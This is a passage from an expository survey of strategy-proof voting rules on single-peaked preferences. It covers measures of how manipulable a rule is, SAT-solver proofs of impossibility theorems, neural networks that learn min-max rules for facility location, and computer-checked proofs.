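Lying never hurts her and usually helps. If she knew only the two ballots at 5, she could not rule out that the other two voters would both report 1. In that case, honesty would give her 1, and she would lose that outcome by lying.

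With fixed ballots 1, 3, 3, 5, the score is 2. For a voter whose favorite is 1, it is enough to know that two other voters report 5. Alternative 1 needs five of the nine ballots to win, and it can get at most four (one fixed ballot, her own and the two she doesn't know). If the unknown ballots are 2 and 5, the outcome is 3 when she reports honestly and 5, which she prefers, when she reports 5. Knowing only one ballot would not be enough, because the other three voters might all report 1, and then her honest ballot would make 1 win. Moving the two fixed ballots at 3 to other alternatives between 1 and 5 would not change the score.

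For odd n, a score of (n + 1)/2 requires (n − 1)/2 ballots at each end, so the median is the only anonymous, unanimous min-max rule that reaches it. For even n, the highest score is n/2, and the median with an agreed default reaches it.

### Why the comparisons disagree about the median

The table compares six rules for five voters and five alternatives. "Protected group" means the largest group size at which no group has an obvious manipulation.

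| Fixed ballots | Obviously strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked | Rankings that can manipulate, out of 120 | Protected group | Ballots needed for a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 (median) | No | 104 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 (second-lowest peak) | No | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | No | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | No | 104 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes | 76 | None | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (lowest peak) | Yes | 55 | None | 1 |

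The median is as manipulable as any anonymous rule under the 2016 comparison, but the most resistant to manipulation under Yoshimura's. Yoshimura briefly explains the first result. If we fix the other voters' ballots, any anonymous min-max rule elects the median of the remaining voter's report and two points u ≤ v. Under the k-th lowest peak rule with 1 < k < n, the other voters can produce any such pair by casting k − 1 ballots at u and n − k at v. So a voter can gain under the median whatever she can gain under any anonymous min-max rule.

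But she can use such an opportunity only if she knows that the others have voted this way. Arribillaga and Massó count a ranking as manipulable if a lie helps the voter in even one profile, however much she would have to know to recognise it. Yoshimura counts the ballots she must know before she can lie without risk. Under the median, the voters whose ballots she doesn't know can make almost any alternative win, including her true favourite, so she must know many ballots to rule out that honesty would have been better.

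Counting manipulable profiles, which neither measure does, ranks the rules in yet another order. Maus, Peters and Storcken proved in 2007 that if there are at least three alternatives and more voters than alternatives, one rule has the fewest manipulable profiles among anonymous, tops-only rules that can elect every alternative. It elects a fixed status quo unless all voters report the same peak. Yoshimura shows that this rule's score is only 1. If a voter knows one ballot that names an alternative other than her favourite, and she prefers that alternative to the status quo, she can safely vote for it because her favourite can't win.

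Comparing two rules profile by profile may not rank them. Arribillaga and Massó give an example with three voters on the interval from 0 to 1, comparing the median with the rule that adds two fixed ballots at 1/2.

- With peaks 1, 1 and 1/4, the second rule elects 1/2. If the third voter prefers 3/4 to 1/2, she can get it by reporting 3/4. Nobody can gain under the median, which elects 1.
- With peaks 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4, both rules elect 1/2. If the third voter prefers 1/4 to 1/2, she can get it under the median by reporting 1/4, but nobody can gain under the second rule.

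A committee that expects mostly single-peaked preferences should also consider which voters the proofs rely on. The voter who lies safely in Yoshimura's proof likes one end of the line best and its neighbour least, like a housemate who wants 16 degrees but would rather have 25 than 17. The 2016 comparison also counts voters who rank just one pair of distant alternatives in the wrong order.

Some rules outside Moulin's family also get the same Yoshimura score as the median. Every anonymous, tops-only rule scores n/2, rounded up, if it elects any alternative that a majority ranks first and the winner still wins when a voter changes their top choice to it. Plurality voting with a fixed order for breaking ties meets these conditions, so for odd n it scores as high as the median, although voters can manipulate it even when all preferences are single-peaked.

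## 2009 to 2026: finding the decisive profiles by computer

Each proof of necessity so far required someone to think of the right profiles. A finite line has finitely many profiles and outcomes, so a computer can search for the right profiles. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, brought this method to social choice theory. They translated axioms into logic and passed them to a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

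### A voting rule as a list of yes-or-no questions

Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, give a standard translation for rules that elect one alternative, which also works on a line. With two voters and three alternatives, each voter has four single-peaked rankings, so there are 16 profiles and 3^16 = 43,046,721 voting rules. The translation uses 48 variables, one for each profile R and alternative x, which is true exactly when the rule elects x at R. The axioms become *clauses*, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold.

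- At every profile, the rule elects at least one alternative (16 clauses).
- At every profile, it does not elect both of any two alternatives (48 clauses).
- If both voters have their peak at x, it elects x (6 clauses).
- If a voter can turn profile R into R′ by lying, and her ranking in R puts x above y, the rule does not elect both y at R and x at R′ (208 clauses, leaving out repetitions).

The assignments that satisfy all 278 clauses are exactly the unanimous, strategy-proof rules. By the min-max theorem there are nine, one for each choice of β_1 and β_2 from the three alternatives. We can also get this number from the clauses alone. Unanimity fixes the outcome at six profiles. In five of the other ten, voter 1's peak lies to the left of voter 2's. One of these five is the extreme profile with peaks 1 and 3, where the outcome is β_1, and strategy-proofness then determines the outcomes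 at the other four.

| β_1 | Outcome if the peaks are 1 and 2 | Outcome if the peaks are 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

For the first row, suppose voter 2 has the ranking 3, 2, 1 and gets 1, her last choice. She would prefer any other outcome, so no other report of hers can change it, and the outcome is also 1 when her peak is 2. Now let voter 1's ranking be 2, 1, 3 and voter 2's peak be 3. The outcome isn't 3, because voter 1 could get 1 by reporting a peak at 1. It isn't 1, because voter 2 could get 2 by reporting a peak at 2, by unanimity. So it is 2. If voter 1's ranking is 2, 3, 1 instead, the outcome must also be 2, since she could get 2 by reporting 2, 1, 3. The other rows follow in the same way, and β_2 determines the five profiles in which voter 1's peak lies to the right of voter 2's.

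Without the unanimity clauses, 24 rules remain. Tang and Lin made the corresponding count for two voters who can have any of the six rankings. They required monotonicity (a winner still wins if no voter moves anything above it), which is equivalent to strategy-proofness when all rankings are allowed.

| Alternatives the rule can elect | Rules if all six rankings are allowed | Rules on the line |
|---|---|---|
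| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 17 | 24 |

When all rankings are allowed, the only two rules that can elect every alternative are the dictatorships of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Restricting voters to the rankings allowed on the line adds seven rules, all in that row.

### Getting a proof out of a solver

A solver normally stops at the first solution. To find the others, we add a clause requiring the next rule to differ from this one at some profile, and run the solver again. After nine rounds, the 278 clauses and the nine new ones cannot all be satisfied, so there are no other rules. This proves the min-max theorem for unanimous rules with two voters and three alternatives.

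That proof may be long and hard to read. Programs can shorten it by extracting a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a set of clauses that cannot all hold, although the rest can if we remove any one. For example, let β_1 = 1, and add the clause that the outcome is not 1 when voter 2 changes her ranking from 3, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 3. Five clauses are enough for a contradiction: these two, the clause that the profile after the change has an outcome, and two that prevent voter 2 from moving the outcome from 1 to 2 or 3. They involve only two profiles, one of them extreme.

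Geist and Peters work through a larger example. They ask whether a rule for three voters, who may hold any ranking of three alternatives, can be strategy-proof and elect an alternative whenever a majority ranks it first. Their formula has 648 variables and 12,048 clauses, and a solver shows that it is unsatisfiable in much less than a second. The minimal unsatisfiable subset involves only five of the 216 profiles.

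| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | none |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | none |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 |
| E | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 |

*Proof.* At C, the rule can't elect 1, because voter 2 could move to D and get 3. It can't elect 3, because voter 1 could move to E and get 2. So it elects 2. At A, it can't elect 2, because voter 3 could move to B and get 1. But it can't elect 1 or 3 either, because voter 2 could move to C and get 2, her favourite. No outcome is left for A. ∎

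The proof uses ten clauses. (Geist and Peters count nine, with one for each of the four lies, but the lie that leads from A to C needs two, to exclude both 1 and 3.)

Profile C is Condorcet's cycle, which cannot occur on a line. If we allow only single-peaked rankings, 64 profiles and 192 variables remain, and the formula has exactly one solution, the median. With an odd number of voters, a majority at each extreme profile ranks the same end of the line, 1 or m, first, so the majority condition determines all the fixed ballots. Therefore, for every odd number of voters and every length of line, a rule on the full single-peaked domain is strategy-proof and always elects a majority's first choice if and only if it is the median rule.

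### From one size to every size

A solver's answer covers only one number of voters and one number of alternatives. To extend it, we need an induction step, which usually turns a rule for a larger case into a rule for a smaller one, so that if no rule exists for the smaller case, none exists for the larger.

Tang and Lin did this for Arrow's theorem about group rankings. To remove an alternative, they put it last in every ranking. To remove a voter, they had two voters always cast the same ballot. Most of the work is showing that some choice of alternative, or of the two voters, leaves a rule without a dictator. The remaining case, with two voters and three alternatives, has only 36 profiles but 6^36, or about 10^28, possible rules. Their formula for it had 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, and a solver refuted it in less than a second.

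Tang and Lin also listed the rules that satisfy one of Arrow's axioms, which requires the group's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how voters rank those two. There are 94 such rules. Four copy or reverse one voter's ranking, and the other 90 each produce at most two different group rankings. Tang and Lin turned this pattern into a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

Geist and Endriss, in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2011), went further on a related problem, how to extend a ranking of alternatives to a ranking of sets of them. They proved one induction step for a whole class of axioms, so a program could test combinations drawn from 20 axioms without further human proofs. The program found 84 impossibility theorems.

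On a line, only an end alternative can be ranked last, so the alternative to remove must be an end. Merging two voters works as before, and Roy and Sadhukhan's induction for lottery rules begins the same way.

Geist and Peters write that they know of no induction step on the number of voters for their majority example, short of using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Merging voters into three blocks nearly provides one. Suppose a rule for n voters satisfies both axioms, and the voters are divided into three blocks, any two of which form a majority. Letting each block vote as one gives a rule for three voters that also satisfies both axioms. The new rule is strategy-proof because the members of a block can change their ballots one at a time, and none of these changes moves the outcome higher in their shared true ranking. Suitable blocks exist for every odd n from 3 and every even n from 6,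 so only n = 4 needs a separate check.

Without an induction step, a result that holds in small cases can fail in larger ones. Nakada and Yoshimura's theorem about the median is true for three voters but false for five. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) uses a SAT solver to prove a conjecture in voting theory for six alternatives and to refute it for seven.

Chatterjee and Sen, in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), object that some existing induction proofs of the classic theorems offer more insight than the computational ones. This criticism is fair when the theorem is already known and the base case is tiny, but it is weaker for later results, where the base case is the hard part and nobody had a proof.

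### Searches that people could not do by hand

Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, studied rules that may elect several alternatives in a tie and use only the outcomes of majority votes between pairs. A voter prefers one set of winners to another if its eventual winner is better for her, or at least as good, whatever order breaks the tie. Brandt and Geist proved that with five or more alternatives, no such rule is both efficient and strategy-proof. (On a line with an odd number of voters the conflict disappears, because the median rule qualifies.)

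Five alternatives allow 1,024 patterns of majority votes and about 10^18 rules of this kind. Only 12 of the patterns differ if we ignore the names of the alternatives, which keeps the formula small enough to solve in seconds. The first minimal unsatisfiable subset contained 55 of the formula's more than three million clauses. Giving the solver random samples of the patterns instead of all of them produced a subset of 16 clauses. This subset led to a proof that people can check, which also showed that seven voters are enough for the impossibility, while the general construction would have needed up to 19.

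The solver also found unexpected rules. Under a more cautious way of comparing sets, earlier results suggested that the well-known bipartisan set might be the most selective strategy-proof rule based on majority votes. Within seconds, the solver produced a more selective one for five alternatives.

In 1988 Moulin proved that under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by not voting. His proof used four alternatives and 25 voters. With another computer search, Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that 12 voters are enough and that with four alternatives and at most 11 voters some rule avoids the problem.

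With 12 voters there are more than 10^16 profiles, too many to write down. The three researchers first proved the result for rules that use only the majority margins, and found that the proof used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings. They then restricted the formula for all rules to those 10 rankings, and it was still contradictory. The small domains in Achuthankutty and Roy's theorem could save as much work on a line. Three voters with ten thermostat settings have about 134 million single-peaked profiles, but only 5,832 on the smallest top-connected domain. An impossibility proved there also holds on the full domain, because any rule that satisfies the axioms on the full domain also satisfies them on the smaller one.

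Lotteries need a different kind of solver, since probabilities are not yes-or-no variables. Brandl, Brandt and Geist, in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016), used one that combines logic with linear inequalities. They proved that if there are at least four voters and four alternatives, and voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no random rule is efficient and strategy-proof and also treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. Their strategy-proofness is weaker than Gibbard's, as it forbids only lies whose lottery stochastically dominates the truthful one. The solver could not handle all of the roughly one million profiles, so they started from one profile at which a popular rule is inefficient and added about 10,000 others that voters could reach from it by at most four changes of ballot.

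Recent work uses larger formulas. Eberl and Lederer, in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), consider rules that combine voters' rankings into one group ranking, where each voter wants the group ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs as possible. They prove that with four or more alternatives, no such rule that is anonymous and unanimous is strategy-proof. Their base case with two voters and five alternatives has 14,400 profiles with 120 possible outcomes each, which gives about 1.7 million variables. Solvers refute this formula in less than a minute, and do the same for four voters and four alternatives.

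The number of voters is still an obstacle because the number of profiles grows exponentially with it. For this reason, *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), a paper on electing committees, replaces SAT solvers with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises over whole numbers and fractions together.

### Learning the fixed ballots

A committee that already knows it wants a min-max rule still has to find fixed ballots that suit its likely voters. Narasimhan, Agarwal and Parkes treated this as a learning task in *Automated Mechanism Design without Money via Machine Learning* (2016). They searched a family of classifier-like rules for the strategy-proof rule closest to a given target, including for voters with single-peaked preferences.

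Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes, in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2018), built Moulin's formula into a neural network called MoulinNet. The network takes a set S of voters as a list of n numbers, with +1 for each member and −1 for everyone else, and returns β_S. Every weight on these numbers is negative or zero, and the network combines the weighted sums only by taking maximums and minimums. Adding a voter to S therefore never raises β_S, so the ordering condition holds whatever the network learns, and every rule it produces is strategy-proof. As in the median formula for unequal voters, the network needs to evaluate only the set of the k voters with the lowest peaks, for each k, rather than all 2^n sets.

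In the main test, five voters have peaks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rule places one or more facilities. Each voter cares about the distance to the nearest one. MoulinNet uses a separate min-max rule for each facility. This is strategy-proof, but other strategy-proof rules exist when there are several facilities, and nobody had a complete list. A second network, RegretNet-nm, therefore does not use Moulin's formula and learns to keep the average gain from lying small. The table gives the average distance to the nearest facility.

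| Facilities | Best rule that uses fixed percentiles of the peaks | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Best locations if nobody lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0708 |
| 3 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0083 |

With one facility, the network almost recovers Black's rule, the median, which is optimal and has an expected average distance of exactly 1/5. Learning helped more when voters had unequal weights. With nine voters and three facilities, where two voters counted five times as much as the others, MoulinNet reached 0.043, compared with 0.056 for the best percentile rule and 0.053 for the best choice of three dictators.

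RegretNet-nm is only approximately strategy-proof. In the main test, the average gain from the best lie was between 0.0003 and 0.0024. Golowich and colleagues give a profile with three facilities where a voter whose peak is at 0.06 can bring a facility to her peak by reporting a point between 0.4 and 0.6.

For a single facility, learning is often unnecessary. Jennings and colleagues calculate the best strategy-proof rules directly for several measures of distance and several distributions of peaks. Later work has concentrated on multiple facilities, where the theory is incomplete. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses language models in place of the specialised networks.

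### Proofs that a computer checks

Endriss's *Automated Reasoning for SCT* (2019) distinguishes finding a proof automatically from verifying an existing one. Verification came first for Arrow's theorem. Freek Wiedijk formalised a proof in the proof checker Mizar in 2007, and Tobias Nipkow formalised one in Isabelle in 2009. In such systems a person supplies the steps, and the program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic.

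A result from a SAT solver can be wrong because the solver has a bug or because the formula doesn't express the intended theorem. Many solvers write out a proof of unsatisfiability that a small independent program can check, but as Brandt and Geist point out, this doesn't protect against a faulty formula. They preferred to extract a proof that people can read. Manuel Eberl went further and verified the 2016 impossibility theorem for lotteries in Isabelle.

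*EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) concerns the division of indivisible goods among people. A division is EFX if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own, whichever single good is removed from that other share. Whether such a division always exists was a well-known open problem until a SAT solver unexpectedly produced a counterexample. The program DRAT-trim checks the solver's proofs of unsatisfiability, and the proof assistant Lean 4 verifies that the formula expresses the intended statement.

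Formalising an axiom for a computer can also expose mistakes in it. When Brandt and Geist formalised their version of strategy-proofness for Nitpick, a tool that searches for counterexamples to statements in Isabelle, they discovered that a definition published in 1979 was inaccurate and that other authors had repeated it. Nitpick could handle only three alternatives, or four after its author helped to optimise the formalisation, whereas their theorem applies only to five or more.
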